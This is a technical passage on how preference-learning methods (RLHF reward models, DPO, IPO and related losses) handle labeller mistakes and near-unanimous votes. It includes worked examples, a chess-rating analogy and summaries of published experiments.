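Christiano and colleagues brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, whatever the reward difference. Regular mistakes are plausible because contractors judged hundreds or thousands of pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds per answer on average.

The evidence for the 10% figure is thin. Christiano and colleagues list it among several changes that they found helpful in early experiments, and they cite tests that remove parts of the method one at a time, but none of those tests removes the random-answer assumption. The tests also used synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so removing the assumption would have shown its effect only for a labeller who never makes careless mistakes. On Atari games, human labels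 often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Careless mistakes could explain this gap, but Christiano and colleagues also suggest disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the 2017 paper doesn't explain its choice of 10%. They estimated the lapse rate from data instead. Their participants learned a simple driving game whose goal was to maximise profit, then compared short stretches of driving. Knox and colleagues wrote the lapse rate as σ(c), which keeps it between 0 and 1, and fitted the constant c together with each of three preference models. They measured the loss using ten-fold cross-validation.

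| Preference model | Loss without a lapse rate | Loss with a fitted lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the clip | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Regret, the shortfall from the best possible driving | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix of the components of regret | 0.548 | 0.548 |

Knox and colleagues started the fit from lapse rates of 1%, 10% and 50% and reported the best loss for each model. The lapse rate still made no difference to the loss to three decimal places. They called this surprising and left the lapse rate out of their further analysis.

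Their filtering of the data is a likely explanation. Of 143 participants, they removed 58 who scored too low on a test of the rules. They then removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the car hit a sheep to one in which it didn't, which left 50 people who had never made this mistake. Hitting a sheep is so bad in this game that these comparisons were near-unanimous, and votes against the majority on such pairs are the main evidence for a lapse rate.

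The removals suggest that lapses were common. Of the 85 people who passed the test of the rules, 35 (41%) chose a sheep collision at least once. The 5% error rate implied by Christiano's assumption would produce that figure if each person saw about ten such pairs. Some of the 35 may have misunderstood the game rather than lost concentration, but either way, under the ordinary logistic link their answers would have counted as real evidence about the reward.

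A second explanation is that the three models predicted few votes with much confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would get a loss of 0.548 if every pair were split about 76 to 24, and a cap has little effect at that level of agreement. The result is good evidence that developers can omit a lapse rate when labels have been strictly filtered and most pairs are contested, but weak evidence about unfiltered labels on one-sided pairs.

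### How the gradient fades on a contradicted label

The slope of the capped link is (1 − ε)σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). Dividing it by F(d) gives the size of the gradient for one vote:

F′(d)/F(d) = (1 − σ(d)) · w(d), where w(d) = (1 − ε)σ(d)/F(d).

The first factor is the ordinary logistic gradient. By Bayes' rule, w(d) is the probability that the labeller was paying attention, given the vote. The capped link therefore reduces each vote's influence in proportion to how likely the vote is to be random.

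In the earlier example, a labeller records a page of random characters as better than a good explanation, although the model scores the explanation 5 units higher. With ε = 0.1, w(−5) is 0.11, and the gradient falls from 0.993 under the ordinary logistic link to 0.107. Offsetting the mistake then takes 17 correct labels at the same distance, instead of 148. The gradient is largest, at 0.63, when d is about −1.5 and the modelled probability of the recorded label is 22%. As d becomes more negative, the gradient shrinks roughly like 18·exp(d).

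The drawback is that the model learns more slowly when it is wrong. If every vote on a pair is correct but the model starts at d = −5, gradient descent takes about 2.5 times as long to bring d up to zero as it would without the cap. From d = −8 it takes nearly 20 times as long. A new reward model starts with small score differences, so this matters mainly when developers retrain an existing model on labels that contradict it.

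### Capping, smoothing and correcting

Many methods treat mistakes as flipped labels instead of random answers. The labeller has a preference that follows the logistic curve, and with probability η the dataset records the opposite one. The chance of a recorded vote for Response 1 is then

(1 − η)σ(d) + η(1 − σ(d)) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(d),

which is the capped link with ε = 2η. A flip rate of 5% and a lapse rate of 10% are the same model, because half of all random answers match the labeller's real preference anyway. Papers often use ε for both quantities, so it is worth checking which one a given figure refers to.

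Three losses make use of the flip rate. With ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) for the ordinary logistic loss and d for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, they are:

- capped likelihood: −log(η + (1 − 2η)σ(d))
- label smoothing: (1 − η)ℓ(d) + ηℓ(−d)
- noise-corrected loss: [(1 − η)ℓ(d) − ηℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2η).

When one response always wins a pair, the loss under the capped likelihood keeps falling as d grows, approaching −log(1 − η) instead of zero, so the optimum is still at infinity. After 1,000 units of training time, d reaches 6.8, compared with 6.9 under the ordinary logistic link.

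Label smoothing does stop the drift. It treats each vote as a poll in which a share η of people voted the other way. The derivative of the loss is σ(d) − (1 − η), which is zero at

d = log((1 − η)/η).

For η = 0.05, the loss is lowest at a score difference of d = 2.94, and beyond that point the gradient pushes the scores back together. Conservative DPO uses this loss with β times the log-ratio margin ρ in place of d.

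The noise-corrected loss subtracts the term that label smoothing adds. To see why, suppose the correct label would give a loss of ℓ(d). The dataset records that label with probability 1 − η and the opposite one with probability η, so the average of the corrected loss is

[((1 − η)² − η²)ℓ(d)] / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(d).

The terms in ℓ(−d) cancel, and the numerator's factor (1 − η)² − η² equals 1 − 2η. So if η is correct, training on the noisy labels is on average the same as training on clean ones. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this correction to DPO in 2024 and called the result robust DPO. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations, it was less affected by noisy labels than ordinary DPO and the existing heuristic fixes.

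The loss can behave badly on a single pair even though it is right on average. Its gradient for one vote has size 1 − σ(d) + η/(1 − 2η), which never falls below 0.056 when η = 0.05. If one response wins every comparison, d grows in proportion to training time, reaching about 58 after 1,000 units, and the loss falls without limit.

The table compares the losses at η = 0.05, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 10%.

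| Loss | d from a 69% vote | d from a 90% vote | d on an always-won pair | Gradient on a mislabelled pair at d = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 0.80 | 2.20 | grows like log t | 0.99 |
| Capped likelihood | 0.90 | 2.83 | grows like log t | 0.11 |
| Label smoothing | 0.71 | 1.82 | stops at 2.94 | 0.94 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.90 | 2.83 | grows like t | 1.05 |

With many votes on a pair, the capped likelihood and the noise-corrected loss both recover the preference that labellers would have shown without mistakes. Label smoothing moves the estimate in the wrong direction, because it adds noise to votes that are already noisy. With one vote per pair, as in most preference datasets for language models, label smoothing is the only one of the three that keeps d finite without relying on the network or early stopping. Its benefit there comes from regularisation, so it would limit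 d in the same way even if the labels contained no mistakes. It has almost no effect on the influence of a mislabelled pair, which only the capped likelihood reduces.

Tests with simulated labellers show that mistakes can harm training, but they don't show which loss to use. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks in which a program answers the comparisons. One version of the program always identifies the better clip but then flips its answer 10% of the time, so it picks the better clip 90% of the time, however large the difference in reward. Lee and colleagues trained two methods that use the ordinary logistic link, with ten runs of each. Both did fairly well when all the labels were correct, but often did poorly when 10% were flipped.

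They also often did poorly with a program that made its choices according to the Bradley-Terry model, with no added flips. The link was correct there, so noisy labels can hurt performance even when the link matches the labeller. The flipping program is an unusual test for a capped logistic curve because it is right 90% of the time however close the two clips are, so its mistakes carry no information about the size of the reward difference.

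### Grandmasters against amateurs

Chess has a long record of one-sided contests, because open tournaments pair grandmasters with amateurs. A player's rating changes by K times (actual score minus expected score), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. K is 10 for grandmasters. The international federation, FIDE, calculates the expected score from the difference in rating, and its 400-point rule treats any difference above 400 points as 400. Since 1 October 2025, this rule has applied only to players rated below 2650. FIDE uses the full difference for the roughly 70 players rated 2650 or higher.

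The rule has changed several times. According to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*, a player could benefit from it only once per tournament from January 2022 to February 2024. For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) kept the 400-point limit but discarded the most extreme comparisons instead of capping them, by no longer rating games with a gap of 600 points or more if either player is above 2600.

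FIDE's rule differs from a capped link because it limits the rating difference before applying the curve, which leaves predictions unchanged for differences below 400 points. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) reports an explanation by Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, that under the limit a grandmaster's expected score never exceeded 92%, so every win earned at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. Shortly before the change, the elite grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800. Under such a limit, repeated wins over weak opponents can raise a rating indefinitely, much as the noise-corrected loss keeps raising d on an always-won pair.

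Sonas also found that between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points (96.5%) in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. The 400-point rule implies 92%, and Sonas puts the expected score without it at essentially 100%. He suggests that a limit of 500 or 600 points, with expected scores of 96% and 98% respectively, would probably have matched the results better. In his example, a grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 in 13 such games gains 5 rating points with the 400-point limit and loses 5 without it. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura lost 3.4 rating points under the new rule after scoring 5.5 out of 6 at a tournament in Canada.

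These results are stronger evidence against the probit link than for a cap. Sonas's expected scores match a normal curve, Φ(D/283), where D is the rating difference. D was above 600 in all 199 games, so this curve predicts that the favourites would drop at most 3.4 points in total, but they dropped 7. The logistic curve usually associated with Elo ratings, 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), predicts a loss of up to 6.1 points, which is close to 7. Some of the amateurs may also have been improving juniors whose ratings lagged behind their strength. If there were a cap, the favourites' losses would stop falling as the gap widens from 600 to 800 and 1,000 points, but 199 games are too few to show that.

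### Careless labellers or a sincere minority

When nearly all labellers prefer the same response, a lapse rate treats the minority's choices as mistakes, but some of those choices reflect real preferences. Suppose a user asks for a stew recipe, and one response uses pork while the other uses lentils. Of 100 labellers, 95 prefer the pork stew, and five prefer the lentil stew because they don't eat pork.

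Pairwise votes may be unable to distinguish these five people from careless ones. If 95% of labellers have a reward difference of d and the other 5% have exactly the opposite, the overall share for the first response is

0.95σ(d) + 0.05σ(−d) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(d).

This is the capped link with a lapse rate of 10%. The two explanations predict the same share for every value of d, so collecting more anonymous votes can't distinguish between them.

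The choice of link affects the policy, however. The ordinary logistic link gives the pork stew a lead of 2.94. A capped link with ε = 0.09 raises this to 5.2, and at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the pork stew by 181 instead of 19. With ε = 0.1, the fitted lead has no upper limit, because the model treats the preference as unanimous and counts the five dissenting answers as careless.

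Defenders of the cap can reply that the ordinary link doesn't protect the minority either. It uses a single reward scale for everyone and treats the five votes as noise. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either recipe, the optimal policy offers the lentil stew 5% of the time at β = 1, and about once in six trillion responses at β = 0.1. The cap makes this worse, but removing it wouldn't solve the problem, which comes from averaging different people's preferences into one score.

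The capped link also doesn't require a 10% lapse rate. Developers can estimate the rate from comparisons where sincere disagreement is implausible, such as a good answer against a page of random characters. If 1% of votes on those pairs are wrong, then ε = 0.02 and the pork stew's lead is 3.16, close to the ordinary logistic value. At that rate, 1,000 checks would contain about ten errors, which would easily rule out an error rate of 5%. The estimate may be too low for ordinary comparisons, because people probably make more slips when comparing two long answers than on an obvious check.

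A more direct test is to ask the same people again. Suppose 1,000 labellers judge the two recipes twice, some weeks apart, and 5% choose the lentil stew each time. If the dissent comes from independent slips, only two or three people should choose the stew both times. If it comes from a sincere minority, about 50 should. If instead 10% of labellers answer everything at random, about 25 should. Answers to other questions would identify the random labellers, because they would also fail half of the obvious checks. People who avoid pork would pass those checks and dissent again on a recipe for ham. These comparisons require datasets that record which labeller gave each answer.

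Even with repeated answers, the result depends on modelling both kinds of variation well. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) shows that random variation in preferences can combine with random response errors to look like a systematic preference, so people who maximise expected value can appear to seek or avoid risk. A consistent pattern among dissenters is therefore better evidence of a sincere minority if it also appears in their stated reasons.

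Removing suspicious labellers before training carries the same risk as a high lapse rate. Knox and colleagues could reasonably exclude anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, because they had taught every participant that the goal was profit. Chatbot labellers have no agreed goal for many requests, and a similar filter on the two recipes would exclude everyone who doesn't eat pork.

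## DPO and its variants when preferences are nearly certain

In ordinary RLHF, an overstated reward difference affects the policy only through a second stage of training. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips that stage and applies the link function to the policy's own probabilities. The shape of the link near certainty therefore directly affects how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

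### From a reward difference to a margin

The derivation starts from the best policy for a given reward, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

d = r(y1) − r(y2) = βρ, where ρ = log(π*(y1)/π_ref(y1)) − log(π*(y2)/π_ref(y2)).

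The log-ratio margin ρ measures how much more the policy π has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. DPO replaces d with βρ in the logistic loss and trains π to minimise −log σ(βρ). This training requires no sampling from π.

Training starts at the reference policy, where the margin ρ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log probability of the child-friendly explanation of the sky by 3 and lowers that of the technical one by 5, so that ρ = 8. At β = 0.1, βρ is 0.8, the reward difference that corresponds to a 69% preference.

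The same substitution works for any link F and gives the loss −log F(βρ). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, which unanimous votes rule out.

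### The argument that the KL penalty stops working

Azar and colleagues fit RLHF and DPO into one general objective. For each prompt, the policy maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the responses for comparison, and p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that people prefer y. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. Their argument then has four steps:

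1. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise this objective with Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of being preferred. The log-odds equal r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant.
2. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds about twice as much as raising it from 50% to 75%.
3. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(m(y)/β), where m(y) is the average of Ψ over the opponents y′. The penalty's strength enters only as the divisor β.
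4. As a preference approaches certainty, the log-odds grow without limit, and so does their ratio to any fixed β. At certainty, the best policy never produces the losing response, whatever β is.

DPO's KL penalty stops restraining the policy entirely only when one response is always preferred (p = 1). When p is lower, a large enough β still restrains it. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either response and a developer wants the trained policy to favour the preferred one by ten to one. This takes a β of about 2 when p is 99%, 3 at 99.9% and 4 at 99.99%. The penalty therefore weakens gradually as p approaches 1, and no single β suits every pair.

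The argument only needs the recorded votes to be unanimous, even if people's preferences aren't. As Azar and colleagues point out, a response that 80% of people prefer can easily win every vote in a small sample. With three votes this happens about half the time, and with one vote the record is always unanimous. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each prompt has one pair and one label, the policies that minimise DPO's loss don't depend on the reference policy for any positive β. This is the same problem of infinite estimates, here affecting the policy itself.

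Replacing the logistic link with another link F doesn't necessarily help. The reward difference in the first step becomes F⁻¹(p) instead of the log-odds, and F⁻¹ is also unbounded for the probit and Cauchy links. A capped link makes the problem worse, since with a 10% lapse rate its inverse already reaches infinity at 95% agreement. By contrast, the inverse of the linear link, 2p − 1, never exceeds 1.

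### A 99% preference at β = 0.1

Azar and colleagues propose a bounded Ψ as a remedy. The simplest choice, Ψ(p) = p, makes the policy maximise the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. They call the resulting method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

Take two responses, with people preferring the first 99% of the time. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the opponents come from the same even split, and β = 0.1. Under the log-odds objective, the reward difference is log 99, and the best policy's odds are

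exp(log 99 / 0.1) = 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹.

For IPO, the first response meets itself half the time and the second response half the time, so its average chance of being preferred is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.745. The figure for the second response is 0.255. The odds are

exp((0.745 − 0.255) / 0.1) = exp(4.9), or about 134.

A policy trained to the first optimum would essentially never give the second response, while one trained to IPO's optimum would give it about once in 135 answers. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

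| Agreement | Policy odds, log-odds objective | Policy odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 12 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 99.9% | 10³⁰ | 147 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 |

The columns differ even at 60%, a moderate preference, so part of the gap comes from units. Near an even split, the log-odds change four times as fast as IPO's difference in average preference. Raising β to 0.4 for the log-odds objective corrects for this and lowers its odds at 99% agreement to about 97,500, which is still more than 700 times IPO's figure. At 99.9%, the odds are about 32 million for the log-odds objective and 147 for IPO. The gap that remains after the correction is due to the shape of the curves near certainty.

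### How IPO learns from single votes

IPO's objective contains preference probabilities that no developer knows. Azar and colleagues turn it into a loss on recorded votes, starting from the fact that the best policy satisfies, for every pair,

ρ = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / β,

where p(y ≻ μ) is the average chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from μ. Minimising the squared difference between the two sides would recover this policy. They prove that replacing the bracket with a single vote, scored 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, gives the same minimum. The proof needs both responses to come independently from the same distribution. Each vote then counts twice, once with the winner named first and once with the loser first, and adding the two terms leaves

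(ρ − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, every recorded vote therefore pulls the winner's margin towards 5, which corresponds to odds of 148 to 1. If 99 votes go one way and one goes the other, the targets of 5 and −5 average to 4.9, as in the example. With a single vote, the target is 5 whether 99% of people would agree or only 60%. The model can then distinguish strong preferences from weak ones only by sharing information across similar pairs.

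As Azar and colleagues say, IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, but in effect it fits a linear link by least squares. For a single pair with many votes, its optimum is 2βρ = 2p − 1, which is the reward difference under the linear link. Least squares also avoids the infinite loss that a contrary vote can cause when the same link is fitted by likelihood.

### Experiments with three and four responses

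Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with no prompts and only a few possible responses. In one, the dataset contained three votes, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained a policy with three parameters for 18,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each setting. DPO learned to always choose A at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. At β = 1, IPO's exact optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

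The set-up favoured this outcome. Azar and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so DPO's fading gradient did little to slow training. With a learning rate of 0.01, 18,000 steps can move each parameter by up to about 180. The experiment confirms what the optimum looks like, but gives little evidence of how quickly a language model would approach it.

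They also report that DPO gives zero probability to any response that never wins a comparison, while IPO lowers its probability only gradually as β falls. They consider this the more common problem, because when there are many possible responses and the dataset is small, some responses will inevitably appear rarely or only once. The dataset they print for this test contains only two votes, A over B and B over A. Neither loss would change C's logit on that data, so the reported result presumably comes from data in which C appeared and lost.

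The last test by Azar and colleagues uses four responses with partly circular preferences. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% figure. But if every pair is compared equally often, DPO's optimum also favours the fourth response. A logistic fit then ranks responses by total wins, as IPO does, and the fourth wins 75% of its comparisons while the first wins about 50%. The difference would have to come from how the pairs were sampled or from training that stopped early.

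### Why ordinary RLHF may be safer

If RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, the KL penalty should have no effect in either method when preferences are unanimous. Azar and colleagues explain why RLHF seems to have less of this problem in practice. The ideal reward difference for a unanimous pair is infinite, but no reward model reaches it, and developers also regularise reward models. The reward model is therefore underfitted, and the policy trains on moderate scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

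The protection is limited. If a reward model learns a reward difference of only d = 3, the best policy at β = 0.1 still favours the preferred response by odds of exp(30), or about ten trillion to one. Ordinary RLHF must therefore also depend on stopping policy training well short of the optimum.

Early stopping also limits how far DPO moves the policy from the reference. Suppose every vote on a pair agrees, the margin ρ is the only adjustable quantity, and plain gradient descent runs for 1,000 units of training time. The margin then reaches about 21.8 at β = 0.1, 6.9 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 10. All three margins would grow without limit if training continued, but at this stopping point a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

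Hu, He and Wipf (2024) argue in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that early stopping and weight decay, which keep DPO away from a degenerate optimum, also undermine the original case for it. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that training can reach any policy. Early stopping and weight decay restrict which policies it can reach, and the best of these for one loss may not be the best for the other. Hu, He and Wipf added the same penalty to both losses in a small simulation. The two methods gave the same policy without the penalty, and their policies moved further apart as it grew. Equivalence to RLHF therefore can't explain DPO's good results by itself.

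### Losses that stop and losses that keep pushing

DPO and IPO both apply a fixed curve to the margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats them as one family with the loss f(βρ), where f can be any of the curves statisticians use to train binary classifiers. The hinge loss gives the existing method SLiC, while three of the other losses matched no existing method for preference training. In the table, x stands for βρ. The probit row, the best x for a 99% vote and the ratios are calculated from the formulas.

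| Loss | f(x) | x when all votes agree | Best x for a 99% vote | Regularisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−x)) | keeps rising | 4.60 | 0.5 |
| Probit | −log Φ(x) | keeps rising | 2.33 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | exp(−x) | keeps rising | 2.30 | 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(x))² | keeps rising | 4.60 | 0.5 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − x) | stops at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − x)² | stops at 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
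| Squared (IPO) | (x − 1)² | stops at 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

The β in Tang and colleagues' version of the IPO loss is twice the β in Azar and colleagues' version, so the example with odds of 134 at β = 0.1 has β = 0.2 in Tang and colleagues' notation.

The logistic, probit, exponential and Savage losses fall as x rises, so a pair with unanimous votes keeps pushing the margin up, but with decreasing force. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat above x = 1. The squared loss rises again above x = 1, so it pulls the margin back down. Label smoothing has a similar effect on the logistic loss because it gives βρ a finite target.

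The loss also affects how much the strength of a preference matters. With many votes on a pair, the hinge loss is minimised at x = 1 whatever the size of the majority, so it treats 51% and 99% majorities alike. The Savage loss has the same optimum as the logistic loss, because it is the squared error of the logistic link's predicted probability. It is not convex when x is below about −0.69, although Tang and colleagues present the family as convex. Its gradient shrinks when a label strongly contradicts the policy, which makes it resistant to mislabelled pairs.

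The regularisation ratio is |f″(0)/f′(0)|. Tang and colleagues derive it by approximating the loss near the reference policy:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½ f″(0)β²ρ².

In the second-order expansion of a loss f(βρ) around ρ = 0, the linear term pushes the margin ρ up and the quadratic term pulls it back towards zero. The two balance at ρ = 1/(kβ), where k = |f''(0)/f'(0)|, so a loss with strength β should behave like the squared loss with strength kβ. The logistic loss should need twice the squared loss's β for the same regularisation, and the probit loss 1.25 times.

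For a smooth, symmetric link fitted by likelihood, the ratio is twice the link's slope at zero. The probit ratio (0.80) and the logistic ratio (0.5) therefore differ only because the links use different units, and rescaling one curve would remove the difference. The ratio does not measure how the links behave in the tails, where they differ most.

The approximation also fails on unanimous pairs. It requires βρ to be small, but it places the optimum for these pairs at βρ = 1/k, which is 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential. Increasing β doesn't help, because ρ shrinks in proportion and βρ stays the same. At the approximate optimum for the exponential loss, the true gradient is still 37% of its value at βρ = 0.

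### The summarisation experiment

Tang and colleagues compared six losses, all those in the table except probit, on a public dataset of summaries with human preference labels. For a fixed standard of quality, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and relabelled the dataset with it. They then trained much smaller policies on the new labels for 20,000 steps each, with a wide range of β and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model to compare each policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed policy on 256 prompts.

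For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The curves of win rate against KL divergence had similar peaks at similar distances, but the best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. The paper is not entirely consistent on this, since its separate discussion of the logistic loss gives a best β of about 1.

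At small β, the losses reached similar KL divergences. At large β, policies trained with the squared and truncated quadratic losses stayed closest to the starting policy, followed by those trained with the hinge loss, while the logistic, exponential and Savage losses moved policies furthest. The ratio only partly predicts this order, because it ranks the exponential loss equal to the squared loss and implies that the hinge loss doesn't restrain the policy at all. Whether a loss eventually stops increasing the reward margin predicts the grouping better.

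In a second test, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. The difference in the best β therefore depends on the set-up.

These results weaken the practical case for replacing DPO's loss, since a developer who tunes β and the length of training can apparently reach the same average quality with any of the six losses. But an average win rate on summaries is a poor test of how the losses behave on near-unanimous pairs, because it would hardly change if a policy had stopped producing a few acceptable but less popular kinds of summary.

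### A margin is not a probability

Azar and colleagues state that IPO always regularises the policy towards the reference. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves ρ, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

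Suppose the reference policy gives each of two explanations a probability of 1%. At β = 0.1, IPO's loss is zero if the trained policy gives the preferred explanation 1% and the other 0.0067%. The loss is also zero if both of those probabilities are a thousand times smaller. In that case, nearly all of the 2% that the reference policy gave the two explanations has moved to text that nobody compared, and nothing in the loss prevents this. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, cite several papers that found DPO lowering the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response.

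Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique best policy requires the comparisons to cover every response that the reference policy can produce, which no language-model dataset comes close to doing. In an appendix, they acknowledge this requirement and show that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the data leave out one of three responses.

The same objection applies to DPO and the rest of the family. As Tang and colleagues describe it, all the smooth losses penalise the average of ρ² over pairs in the dataset when the policy is near the reference. The gradient of the true KL penalty has the same form, but averages over responses from the current policy. While the policy stayed near its starting point in their summarisation runs, the dataset penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 as the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30. Further away, the two no longer rose together.

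Jiang and colleagues propose adding terms that reward the policy for keeping a high probability on the reference model's training text. This restrains responses outside the comparisons but requires access to that text. IPO still has its advantage on one-sided pairs, but the objection refutes the stronger claim that a bounded margin keeps the whole policy near the reference.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

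A bounded target can also be too small to correct the reference policy's ranking. Chen, Malladi and colleagues call a pair correctly ranked when the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. IPO's loss is zero when the policy's log-odds for the preferred response are 1/(2β) higher than the reference policy's. If the reference favours the rejected response by more than that, the pair is still misranked at zero loss. At β = 0.1 the limit is 5, or odds of 148 to 1. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the reference exceeds this limit if its average log probability per token is more than 0.05 higher for the rejected response, which can easily happen for reasons unrelated to quality.

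DPO's optimum for a 99% preference improves the log-odds by 46, so in theory it corrects far more pairs, but trained models behave very differently. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public chat model, on pairs that several people had judged. It ranked 42% of them correctly, against a median of 99% for perfectly optimised policies over a range of β. Correcting for response length raised its accuracy to 54% and barely changed the 99% median.

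They also trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations. In the run they describe in most detail, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when its validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Misranked pairs are harder to correct because, if the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's loss falls below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1 and c = 50, that threshold is 0.007, compared with a starting loss of 0.69.

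This finding counts against the most alarming reading of Azar and colleagues' argument. In their theory, DPO's optimum gives every losing response zero probability, but these runs ended long before reaching that optimum, and DPO usually failed even to make the losing response less likely than the winning one.

Misranking is less clearly a fault. A method that stays close to the reference policy will sometimes keep the reference's order, and even perfectly optimised RLHF does so on some pairs. The policy is also unlikely to generate either of two particular long texts again, so their relative probability matters little to users. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but once the model had moved far from the reference, win rate fell as ranking accuracy kept improving.

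### Prompts where the reference was already good

Hu, Kong and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to DPO, IPO and the smooth losses in Tang and colleagues' family. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if the reference policy already matches human preferences on some prompts and does badly on others, any loss of this kind that improves performance on the second group must worsen it on the first.

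The DPO and IPO losses measure how much the policy changes from the reference, not the quality of its responses. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response and the reference already produces it three times as often as the other. The reference then matches human preferences and needs no change. At β = 0.1, IPO's optimum still multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 12, to about 37 to 1, and DPO's multiplies them by 59,000.

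This shift is damage if the ideal policy is one whose odds equal the odds in people's votes, as Hu, Kong and colleagues define it. A developer who wants the most popular answer every time would consider it an improvement. Matching the votes is more attractive where the minority has a good reason for its preference, as with the lentil stew.

EXPO, an alternative to DPO and IPO, compares probabilities directly. In one version, the policy's share for the preferred response, π(y1)/(π(y1) + π(y2)), moves towards a weighted average of the share of people who prefer it and the reference policy's share. With all the weight on human preferences, a 99% vote gives odds of 99, instead of 99¹⁰ under DPO or 134 under IPO. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on hh-rlhf and on film reviews, with GPT-4 as the judge, EXPO's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than DPO's or IPO's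 did.

### Opponents and repeated rounds

The response IPO favours depends on the opponents in the data, because IPO maximises the chance of beating a response drawn from μ. Chen, He and colleagues prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (February 2026) that no fixed choice of μ guarantees that IPO will rank first a response that beats every other one. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If opponents are drawn equally from all three, A wins 51% of the time on average and B wins 66%, so IPO favours B.

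They also prove that this can't happen when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone preferences satisfy this condition, as do preferences generated by any other increasing link. IPO can therefore change the distances between such responses, but it won't reverse their order if the reference policy is uniform.

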